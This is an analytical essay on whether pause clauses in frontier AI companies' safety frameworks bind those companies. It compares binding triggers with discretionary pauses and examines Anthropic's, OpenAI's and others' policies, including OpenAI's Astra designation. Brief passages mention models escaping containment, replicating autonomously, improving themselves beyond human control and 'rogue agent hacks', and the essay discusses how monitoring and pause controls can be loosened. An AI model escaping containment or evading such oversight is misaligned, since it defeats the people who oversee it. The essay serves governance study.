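# Discretionary Pause Clauses in AI Company Safety Frameworks: Are They Meaningful Commitments?

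## What safety frameworks are and where pause clauses came from

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will look for severe dangers in its most capable models and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies have published one since 2023. Nearly all of them have contained a pause clause, a passage about stopping or delaying work on a model that the company cannot yet make safe enough. In some clauses, the company promises to stop if a named condition holds. In others, it keeps the decision for itself, and AI policy researchers disagree about whether such a clause commits a company to anything.

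### Frontier models and the points where work can stop

Safety frameworks apply to frontier models, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) described as the largest and most powerful AI systems. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the frontier by what models can do and sets no fixed figure for size or computing power, because the boundary shifts as the technology advances. A company writing a framework is therefore making rules for systems that nobody has built yet. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that general progress is predictable but the arrival of any particular skill is not. He compared the situation to a car industry in which each new model might develop a dangerous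 new power.

A company can stop work on a frontier model at any of several stages. During training, engineers run a very large computation that adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Staff can then use the model internally, for instance to write code or run experiments. In a public release, customers use the model through an app or a paid interface, or the company publishes the weights for anyone to download.

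The stage a pause clause covers matters a good deal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the first framework from a major developer, distinguishes deployment risks, which arise when people use a model, from containment risks, which arise from merely possessing one. Containment risks include theft of the weights and a model escaping during internal use. Delaying public release does not prevent theft, so Anthropic made containment measures a condition of training and deployment measures a condition of use, whether by employees or customers.

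Most of a framework deals with matters other than pausing. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared all twelve documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the company says it needs stronger safeguards, such as filters against misuse, monitoring, or better protection of the weights. All twelve companies described safeguards for deployment, and eleven described security for the weights. The documents also cover when the company will test its models, who in the company is accountable, and how it will revise the framework.

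METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had both. Amazon, xAI and the Korean company Naver had conditions only for deployment, Magic and NVIDIA had them only for development, and Cohere had neither. METR counted any framework that included such conditions, even if it did not firmly promise to stop. The counts are as of December 2025, and several companies have rewritten their frameworks since.

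### If-then commitments

Most frameworks are built from if-then commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an if-then commitment as a conditional protocol that triggers a specific response when a model reaches a predefined capability threshold. Amodei described a version that requires a pause, in which Anthropic will neither deploy a system that shows certain dangerous capabilities nor train more powerful ones until certain safeguards are in place.

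Biological weapons are the usual example. Making one today takes considerable expertise, and the worry is that a model could supply it. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined, the "if" is a model that gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares that help with what the tools available in 2021 could provide. G42 referred to someone with only introductory biology experience, and Anthropic to people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree.

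METR had worked out the "then" for the same case two years earlier, in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A developer whose model had this ability would need to ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get the model's help with a weapon. If it could not, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally. The developer would also need security strong enough that no malicious actor could steal the weights. If it could not ensure that, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and avoid developing further models with such abilities until its security was strong enough.

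One dangerous ability can therefore lead to two different stops, each with its own resumption condition, which must be met before the work may restart. The security requirement is needed as well as the filters because a thief could run the model without them. In 2023 Anthropic assumed that someone holding the weights could almost certainly remove a model's trained-in refusals for less than one per cent of what the model had cost to train. A developer that met both requirements could carry on, and METR thought it should be able to, because the same knowledge of biology is useful in medical research.

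### The first policies, 2023

Earlier in 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, had published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter tied the pause to a date and a model, not to any test result. METR, then called ARC Evals, was meanwhile advising companies on an alternative it called a responsible scaling policy.

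METR describes five components of such a policy. The developer states the limits, meaning which observations would show that further scaling is unsafe, and the protections it would need to go beyond them. It also explains how it will evaluate its models and how outsiders can hold it to account. Today's pause clauses come from the remaining component, the response, which covers whether the developer is "prepared to pause further capability improvements until protective measures are sufficiently improved". For the most extreme abilities, such as a potential to cause human extinction, METR suggested that a policy might commit the company to an indefinite pause.

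METR expected the idea to appeal both to people who feared AI and to people who thought those fears premature, because companies could keep building until dangerous abilities appeared and would then halt. METR did not expect voluntary promises to be enough. After readers complained, it edited the page in October 2023 to clarify that it did not intend these policies to replace regulation.

The same page includes an exception. METR worried that careful companies would slow down while careless ones raced ahead, so it suggested that a developer might in some scenarios continue its own scaling if it judged the risk from its rivals' scaling unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. The competitor-contingent clause,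 whose force depends on what rivals do, therefore dates from the original proposal.

Anthropic adopted the idea on 19 September 2023, before METR had published its own page, and credited ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano. Its policy sorted models into AI safety levels, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself autonomously. Anthropic wrote in bold type that it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant level.

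The policy also describes how a pause would begin. Anthropic promised to test a model every three months and each time its effective compute grew fourfold. (Effective compute is roughly the computing power it would have taken to train the model without any improvement in technique.) It aimed to set the tests so that a model would fail them at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected the danger to begin. A model that narrowly passed one test could grow at most fourfold before the next, which would put it at about two-thirds of that level.

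If a model triggered a test and the containment measures for the next safety level were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue training. If the measures were not ready, it would pause training and investigate. If its staff concluded that the test had been too strict and the model was not close to dangerous, they would write a new test, update the policy and resume training. If they concluded that the danger was close, training would stay paused until the company had defined the next safety level and put its containment measures in place. Anthropic also promised to immediately lock down the weights of any model that had already reached the next level, and to consider deleting them.

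The policy left some room for judgment. Anthropic's own staff ran the tests and interpreted them, and its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic also said it might loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. But the policy required Anthropic to stop once its staff had confirmed the danger and found the safeguards missing, and the company committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

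### Pauses with a condition attached

The best-known early defence came a month later in *RSPs are pauses done right*, by Evan Hubinger (2023), a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped draft its policy. He argued that anyone who calls for a pause presumably has in mind some condition for ending it, and would do better to ask companies and governments to adopt that condition in writing. He also thought such promises were easier to obtain, because the strictest terms would apply only to future models and companies give up possible future gains more readily than present ones.

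In a further step of Hubinger's plan, governments would base binding regulation on the companies' policies. A defender of the open letter replied to the post that, before that happened, a single company that paused until it believed things were safe would face the same competitive pressure that had driven it to scale. That pressure would discourage the company from starting a pause, then push it to lift the pause as quickly as possible. In early 2025, another reader commented on *RSPs are pauses done right* that voluntary policies had never seemed likely to make companies pause unilaterally, and that Hubinger's slogan was roughly right only for policies with the force of law. That comment removes the slogan's support for voluntary clauses, though I don't think it refutes Hubinger, whose account of success always included governments.

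People close to the idea also disagree about its purpose. Another commenter there quotes a later interview in which Holden Karnofsky, whom METR had thanked in 2023 for help with framing, said the policies were never meant as a promise to pause regardless of what others did. METR's exception for racing rivals supports his account. Anthropic's first policy mostly does not, because a footnote rules out treating a model as acceptable on the grounds that competitors' models are equally dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still summarized the 2023 text as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

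### The Seoul commitments

The idea spread to the rest of the industry at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government announced that they had agreed, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, is more exact. Each company agrees to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to set out processes for continuing to develop and deploy a model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. If no mitigation can keep the risk below them, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

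That last sentence has a condition and a consequence, and it covers development as well as release. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and assesses the risk itself. The commitments are explicitly voluntary, and companies may change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly.

Signatories had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish a framework. The deadline seems to have had some effect. According to dates compiled in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published before Seoul, Naver and Magic followed in the summer of 2024, and the other seven companies published between 3 and 17 February 2025. Zhu still counted only these twelve companies in September 2026. Four more companies had joined the original sixteen signatories, and METR's list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named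 six of the twenty that had published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Companies revise these frameworks. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its own by July 2026, and in February 2026 it removed the pause pledge it had made in 2023. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so the exact wording now matters legally.

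The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that companies were publishing fuller frameworks but that these had "weak teeth", in part because some lacked clear decision authority. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025), which scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, began by asking what the documents commit each company to do. In 2023 Anthropic told outsiders in advance what would make it stop training. A company that reserves the decision to pause tells them only that it might stop, so it is unclear whether it has promised anything.

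## How a binding trigger differs from a discretionary pause

A binding trigger requires a company to make a specified pause once a specified condition is met. A discretionary pause is one the company may choose to make but has not promised, even when risk is high. Anthropic has written clauses of both kinds. In February 2026 it removed a pause pledge that Semafor called a binary trigger in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and the policy that replaced the pledge allows more flexible responses.

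Many pause clauses fall between a binding trigger and a discretionary pause, because a company can fix some parts of a clause and leave others open.

### The parts of a pause clause

A hypothetical clause might read, "If a model passes more than seven of our ten danger tests, we will stop training it until our security upgrade is complete." A reader can't tell from this wording alone whether the clause binds the company, even though it looks strict.

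The condition here is a test score. Real frameworks usually combine two conditions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others, sets them out in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The company first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm if released without further safeguards. If it does, the company asks whether the safeguards it has added make further training or release acceptable. A model can therefore cross a capability threshold without a pause if the safeguards are good enough. The invented clause treats them as good enough once the upgrade is finished.

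Someone also has to decide what counts as evidence that the condition holds. This includes choosing the ten tests, deciding how hard the testers should try to draw out a dangerous ability, and settling whether a second attempt counts. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers how a government might run a single AI project, criticises company frameworks for defining their thresholds poorly and generally not naming the tests that would detect a crossing.

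Someone must also declare that the model has passed eight tests, and later that the upgrade is complete. The invented clause doesn't specify who makes these declarations, so the decision would probably fall to the executives who want to release the model.

Readers notice the verb most. Zhu ranks verbs by strength to track how frameworks change. The strongest group is "must", "will" and "commit to", along with plain statements of practice such as "we test every model". The second group is "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", the third is "may", "could" and "consider", and the weakest is "recommend" and "encourage". The invented clause uses "will", which puts it in the strongest group on Zhu's scale.

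The company has promised only to stop training this model, so it could still release the version it already has, let staff use it, or start training a different one the same day. A pause may even cover only one kind of training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported a halt to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

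A company has more options for a model already on the market. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists five: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing a capability or feature, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. A promise to "restrict access" could mean anything from a cap on daily requests to complete withdrawal.

The condition for ending a pause needs to be written as carefully as the condition for starting one. "Until our security upgrade is complete" doesn't specify what kind of thief the upgrade must keep out or who checks that it works. A pause can also end for reasons unrelated to safety. In one scenario in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company will delay its work until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but it may also resume once it no longer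 believes it has a significant lead over competitors.

Finally, the invented clause has no amendment rule and no consequence for a breach. If the board can change "seven" to "eight" at any time, the limit binds the board only as long as it chooses. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation of its own published framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* cautions that the legal meaning of a violation remains unclear. Where no such law applies, a company that breaches its framework mainly risks its reputation with staff, customers and the public.

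### Where discretion enters

A company can exercise discretion when it judges whether the condition holds, when it chooses its response, and when it rewrites the rule. The word "must" restricts only the choice of response.

A company has the most discretion in judging whether a condition has been met when the condition is its own belief. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he thinks companies can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The response is definite, but the trigger is a change of mind inside the company, so an outsider could not show that the condition had been met unless Anthropic's leaders announced it.

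Numerical standards leave companies less discretion, but frameworks contain few of them. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on numerical capability thresholds, and eight received 10 per cent or less. None of the twelve had set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

A numerical limit can still leave a good deal to the company's judgment, including which test run counts. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of the ten tests in the invented clause, independently of the others. It will exceed the limit of seven passes in about 68 per cent of complete runs. If the company may run the whole set three times and count the lowest score, the model has about a 69 per cent chance of staying within the limit at least once, without anyone falsifying a result.

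Tests can also be inconclusive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. A company that has promised to stop when tests show that a model is dangerous may carry on after such a result, while one that has promised to stop unless tests show that the model is safe has to pause. Both promises can use the same verb and the same tests, so whether an inconclusive result requires a pause depends on how the condition is worded.

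Whether a model crosses a limit also depends on the baseline. A company with a fixed baseline compares its model with the tools available at a set date, such as 2023. A company that uses marginal risk counts only the danger its model adds to that already posed by other developers' models, so a rival's release can bring a model back under the limit even though the model hasn't changed. The Frontier Model Forum warns that fixed baselines could hold back developers while less careful ones continue, and that marginal comparisons could let many small increases in risk build up into a large one, which it calls "risk creep".

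The verb in a pause clause affects how firmly the company is bound to a particular response. In one appendix, Anthropic says it "will delay" development and deployment as needed in two stated scenarios, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside them. A company can keep a promise to consider pausing by seriously discussing it, whatever it then decides. Even a firm verb can leave the response open. "We will take appropriate measures" commits the company to act but lets it choose the measures.

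A company can escape a duty without breaching it by rewriting the rule. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions and traced 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75 per cent, the company had weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework's binding text. For instance, Google DeepMind's framework had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of what would cross one threshold, but the next version referred only to "historical rates". Some of these changes may reflect what a company has learned, and the 75 per cent figure excludes commitments that companies added.

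Reading the verbs alone is a poor test of a commitment. Zhu considered counting only changes in verb strength but rejected the idea because most of the material changes altered something else, such as the scope of the promise, who was responsible or what would follow. A company could therefore keep every "will" in its framework and still make its commitments much weaker.

Current law barely slows such revisions. California gives a large developer thirty days after a material change to publish the revised framework and a justification. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to send each update, with a changelog, to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Neither rule makes a company wait before relying on the new text.

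The lack of a slow amendment rule is a serious gap for anyone who wants a pause clause to work as a precommitment, which means limiting one's own later choices because one expects to be tempted. A member of Anthropic's board, quoted by Semafor, contrasted the company's new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The image comes from Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. A slow amendment rule would similarly keep a company from dropping its pause clause as soon as it was tempted to.

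### What it takes to be bound

A company that wants a binding trigger has to define its tests before any model comes near the limit. It needs to specify the tasks, the pass mark, what help testers may give the model, and which run counts. It also needs to set the standard for its safeguards beforehand. Otherwise, it could start the pause under a strict rule and end it under a loose one.

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance. It explained that predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. One compromise would be to let testers add a test at any time but require a formal amendment to remove one. The company would then have some protection against new dangers, though it might have to pause because of an outdated test.

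The person who declares that a model has crossed the limit should have no stake in the answer. That rules out anyone whose bonus depends on the release, and arguably anyone who holds shares in the company, which at a start-up may be most of the staff. An outside panel could make the declaration if testers sent it their results directly, since an executive who received the results first could decide how much the panel saw.

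The decision-maker also needs the power to stop compute, the chips on which the model trains or runs. A large training run can occupy thousands of chips, sometimes in another company's data centre. An instruction to stop is useful only if the engineers and the data-centre operator have agreed in advance to follow it. Someone on duty must be able to halt the job, and should first save the weights securely so that training can restart from the same point.

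Stopping a model that customers already use takes different preparation. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien et al., 2023) recommended that developers establish triggers, tools, procedures and decision-making authority before they need them. It pointed out that people can discover a dangerous ability long after release, when other firms may have built the model into many of their own products. Switching it off would then break those products.

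For this reason a binding trigger also needs plans for staff and customers. A company can write contracts that don't guarantee a release date and keep an older model available for customers to fall back on. Shutting down a model still causes problems that a fallback can't solve. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* notes that researchers need access to the same model to reproduce earlier results. Staff need to know what they will work on during a pause and whether they will lose pay. The company also has to keep paying for reserved chips, which will sit idle unless it can use them for safety research or for training a model that stays within the limit. If it hasn't planned for any of this, its executives will have strong reasons to find fault with the test result.

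Amending the rule should take long enough that the company cannot use an amendment to cut a pause short. If a pause would last ten weeks, a two-week notice period for amendments does little to protect it. The company can also apply later changes only to models that have not already exceeded the limit, so that nobody can rewrite the rule in response to a particular result.

### What a discretionary pause needs

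A discretionary pause requires fewer rules and procedures than a binding trigger, but it does need a named decision-maker. Otherwise, a company can carry on because nobody decided anything. Companies sometimes make it less clear who decides when they revise their frameworks. Zhu records that Google DeepMind replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function".

The decision-maker should also write down the reason when making the decision. A useful record would include the test results, the state of the safeguards, the alternatives considered and the facts that would change the decision. A record written months later, after an accident or a successful launch, is much less useful because the decision-maker then knows which reason would look best. The company doesn't have to publish every detail, but somebody outside the executive team should receive a full copy.

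Finally, someone must be able to object. An executive who weighs a serious risk and decides to continue under a discretionary clause has broken no rule, so an ordinary channel for reporting misconduct doesn't cover the decision. Anthropic lets staff report noncompliance anonymously but handles disagreement over risk separately. Internal feedback on its risk reports goes to the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy before they decide, and to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. Objections have more influence if they reach the board while it can still stop the release. A company could also add a small binding rule to a discretionary clause by letting an objection delay a release for two weeks.

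Outsiders can check whether a company followed these steps more easily than whether it decided well. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review of whether it followed its main procedures. The review does not assess the substance of its decisions. For a discretionary pause, such a review can cover almost everything the company has promised.

### The same model at two companies

Alder and Birch are invented companies that differ only in their pause clauses. Each has a model that passes eight of ten danger tests, above the limit of seven. Each needs a security upgrade that is ten weeks away and expects a rival to release a similar model in three weeks.

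| Part of the clause | Alder: binding trigger | Birch: discretionary pause |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | More than seven passes | More than seven passes |
| Evidence | First complete run of a published set of tests | Test results and anything else Birch finds relevant |
| Who decides | Outside panel with no shares in Alder | Chief executive |
| Verb | Will pause | May pause |
| What stops | Training, release and internal use, except safety testing | Whatever the chief executive chooses |
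| Resumption condition | Panel confirms that the upgrade works | Chief executive accepts the remaining risk |
| Amendment | Board vote, then 90 days' notice | Board vote, with immediate effect |
| Procedure and breach | Panel publishes its findings and any breach | Chief executive files reasons within a week; head of safety may object to the board, which publishes any breach of procedure |

Once the panel confirms the score of eight, Alder must stop training the model, keep staff from using it for ordinary work and hold back the release. Alder must keep waiting even after the rival launches in week three. The pause will last until at least week ten, and longer if the upgrade is late or fails the panel's checks.

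Alder can still spend more money to finish the upgrade sooner, keep selling its older model, or train another model that stays within the limit. It can also propose an amendment. Ninety days is almost thirteen weeks, so an amendment that the board passes on the first day will take effect only after the upgrade is due. But if the upgrade slips to week sixteen, Alder could release the model under the new rule in week thirteen, about three weeks before its security is ready. Alder could prevent this by specifying that amendments don't apply to models that have already failed the tests.

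An outsider can identify a breach by Alder without knowing anyone's motives. If the panel has published a score of eight and Alder releases the model in week four, Alder has broken its promise. Continued training would be just as clear a breach, but much harder for outsiders to detect. The panel would need access to Alder's computing records, or an employee would have to report it.

The clause requires only that Birch's chief executive make a decision, file the reasons within a week and let the head of safety take an objection to the board. Birch may continue training at once and release the model in week three alongside the rival, offer it only to a few trusted customers, or wait the full ten weeks. Birch might even be more cautious than Alder, for instance by pausing over a model that passes only six tests but behaves strangely in other ways. Alder may do that too, since a binding trigger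 leaves a company free to pause more often than the trigger requires.

Suppose Birch releases in week three. An outsider could call it a breach if the chief executive had filed no reasons, if somebody else had made the decision, if managers had kept the head of safety from reaching the board, or if the record contained a false statement, such as a claim that the upgrade was already finished. The release itself would not be a breach, however reckless it looked. Critics could at least examine the recorded reasons. If the chief executive had argued that the rival's launch made Birch's added risk small, and the rival then postponed, critics could point out that the argument no longer held, but Birch would still have no duty to withdraw the model.

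Alder's clause would lose most of its force if the chief executive decided whether the model had exceeded the limit and the board could amend the clause with immediate effect, even if the rest of it stayed the same. The chief executive could rule that testers had given the model too much help on two of the tests, which would reduce its score to six. Or the board could raise the limit to eight that afternoon, so that a model with eight passes no longer exceeded it. If the clause measured marginal risk, Alder might not need to do either, because the rival's launch in week three could bring the model back within the limit. Alder could then release its model in the same week as Birch. Even though the clause still used the word "will", an outsider would struggle to show that Alder had broken it.

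## What the companies' pause clauses say

At Alder, the invented company with a binding trigger, an outside panel decides whether a model has crossed the limit. Anthropic and OpenAI leave that decision to their own executives, but their clauses otherwise have little in common. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of any model that reaches its highest danger level until it has worked out suitable safeguards. Anthropic promises to delay only models that can automate AI research, and only if its competitors are either well behind or demonstrably careful.

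### Anthropic's two promises to delay

Anthropic makes both promises in an appendix to version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. They apply only to models that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automating AI research and development, which it calls highly capable models. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if it sees or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the change.

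Doubling the rate of progress is a more demanding test than it sounds. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, at double the rate it would grow 81-fold, as much as in two normal years. Anthropic compares the new rate with the fastest it has seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. In July it added that steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools.

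A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would therefore trigger neither promise unless it had also crossed the research threshold. In 2023, such a model was the standard example of a reason to pause. Anthropic now promises to keep safeguards for such a model at least as strong as its present ones. It also recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee it or promise to wait until it can.

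One of the promises to delay applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay both development and deployment as needed until it has one.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry indicate what the argument would have to show. No user, even one backed by a powerful state, should become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. The model should not significantly help malicious insiders either, and internal controls would have to restrain even the chief executive. The developer should also show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own. These recommendations are demanding, but Anthropic only has to make an argument "along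 the lines of" them, and its own executives decide whether the argument succeeds. The company says it can't yet specify which tests would be sufficient.

The delay can also end without any such argument, because it lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It is therefore harder to start than to end, since starting it requires clear evidence about what Anthropic's rivals are likely to build, while ending it requires only a change in Anthropic's belief about its lead. The policy doesn't define a significant lead, either in months or by any measure of ability.

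The other promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall efforts to reduce risk, as far as it can assess them, and will delay its own work as needed until it does.

Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model in January, has clear evidence that nobody else is close, and can't yet show that the model is safe. It has to delay. In April a rival announces that it will have a similar model within weeks, and Anthropic concludes that it has lost its lead. If the rival can show strong safeguards, Anthropic must match them before it continues. If the rival can't, or keeps its safeguards secret, neither promise applies, and Anthropic may resume work with no better safety argument than it had in January.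 A single careless or secretive developer can therefore release Anthropic from both promises, even if a third company has excellent safeguards, because the promise to match safeguards depends on all the competitors. Anthropic accepts this because it thinks a lone pause could let the least careful companies set the pace.

The appendix also includes a scenario that does not involve a pause. If a competitor adopts a safeguard significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost, the company will make a significant effort to catch up but "will not necessarily delay" its models in the meantime. This scenario isn't limited to highly capable models, so it could apply today.

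### What Anthropic does in other cases

In cases that the appendix doesn't cover, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. It added this statement in version 3.1, in April 2026. Anthropic (2026) described the change on its policy web page as clarifying that it can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, as it already could under version 3.0. By that account, the statement gives Anthropic no new permission. It also sets no condition under which the company must pause.

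Anthropic does have to give reasons for continuing. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, which must explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide what to develop and release.

These two officers need the explicit approval of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. If Anthropic relies on marginal risk when it considers industry-wide risk high, it must also publish more of its reasoning, including how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what good it expects to do by continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. This is probably the policy's strongest check on a decision not to pause. But it applies to only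 one argument for continuing, so officers who relied on a model's benefits alone would not need the extra approval.

An outside reviewer must also examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge the risk. Anthropic sends the reviewer the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewer can criticise a decision but can't block it, and the comments may arrive after Anthropic has acted.

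Neither promise to delay appears to apply yet. Anthropic has not found that any current model has crossed its threshold for sharply accelerated AI progress, but a future one soon may, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report on the company's stock market filing. Both promises depend on Anthropic concluding that a model has crossed the threshold, yet the company told investors that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might not recognise a future one in time.

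The policy may change before then. UA.News reports that Anthropic is considering an update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. In November 2026, Amodei proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people in control. Version 3.4 of the policy contains no speed limit, but he wrote that Anthropic had taken voluntary first steps towards following his proposals and hoped to formalise those steps over time.

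### OpenAI's halt at the Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. This condition on release is binding, but OpenAI judges whether it has been met.

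A Critical model creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. In self-improvement, it could cut the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. The instruction is essentially the same in all three areas. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

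OpenAI's instruction is much closer to a binding trigger than anything in Anthropic's current policy, because it applies whatever competitors are doing and stops development as well as release. But OpenAI placed it in a column headed "safeguard guidelines", which leaves some doubt about how strictly the company meant to bind itself.

The resumption condition is also weaker than it first appears. Read literally, it only requires OpenAI to specify the necessary safeguards, which OpenAI could do by writing a document. The framework elsewhere requires a Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so a fair reading is that OpenAI must also put them in place. Even then, OpenAI writes the standard itself and may do so after it has seen the model. The 2025 text refers to detailed standards for High models but has none for Critical ones.

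OpenAI also has a good deal of discretion in judging whether a model has reached the threshold. It sets scores in advance for its automated tests, but a high score only indicates that a model may have crossed the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, weighs the scores with the other evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can reject it, subject to oversight by a committee of the board. Under the framework, the group should also try to recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This would tend to make it prefer a partial pause to a complete one.

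### Astra and the meaning of "halt"

A critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounded extremely high. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached that threshold.

According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. The framework uses the word "halt" for a Critical model, but it calls for extreme caution and additional safeguards for a model that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical. A slowdown was arguably enough at that stage.

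On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. It was the first model OpenAI had designated Critical. The framework now required a halt unless OpenAI had already specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described new security requirements, the strictest of which applied to all work involving Astra. Some of Astra's training and testing already met them, and a significant number of other tasks remained paused until they did. OpenAI could argue that these requirements amount to a Critical standard, which would let it continue the compliant work without breaking its promise. Otherwise, it should have stopped developing Astra altogether. Outsiders can't check whether the requirements meet a Critical standard because the framework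 doesn't describe one.

The same announcement contains a pause rule that is stricter than the framework. OpenAI's monitoring system raises its highest-priority alert when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If staff can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule covers only that activity, though, and OpenAI presented it as part of its "current implementation", so the company can presumably change it without amending the framework.

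In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before it did. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but the 2025 version was still current in early December.

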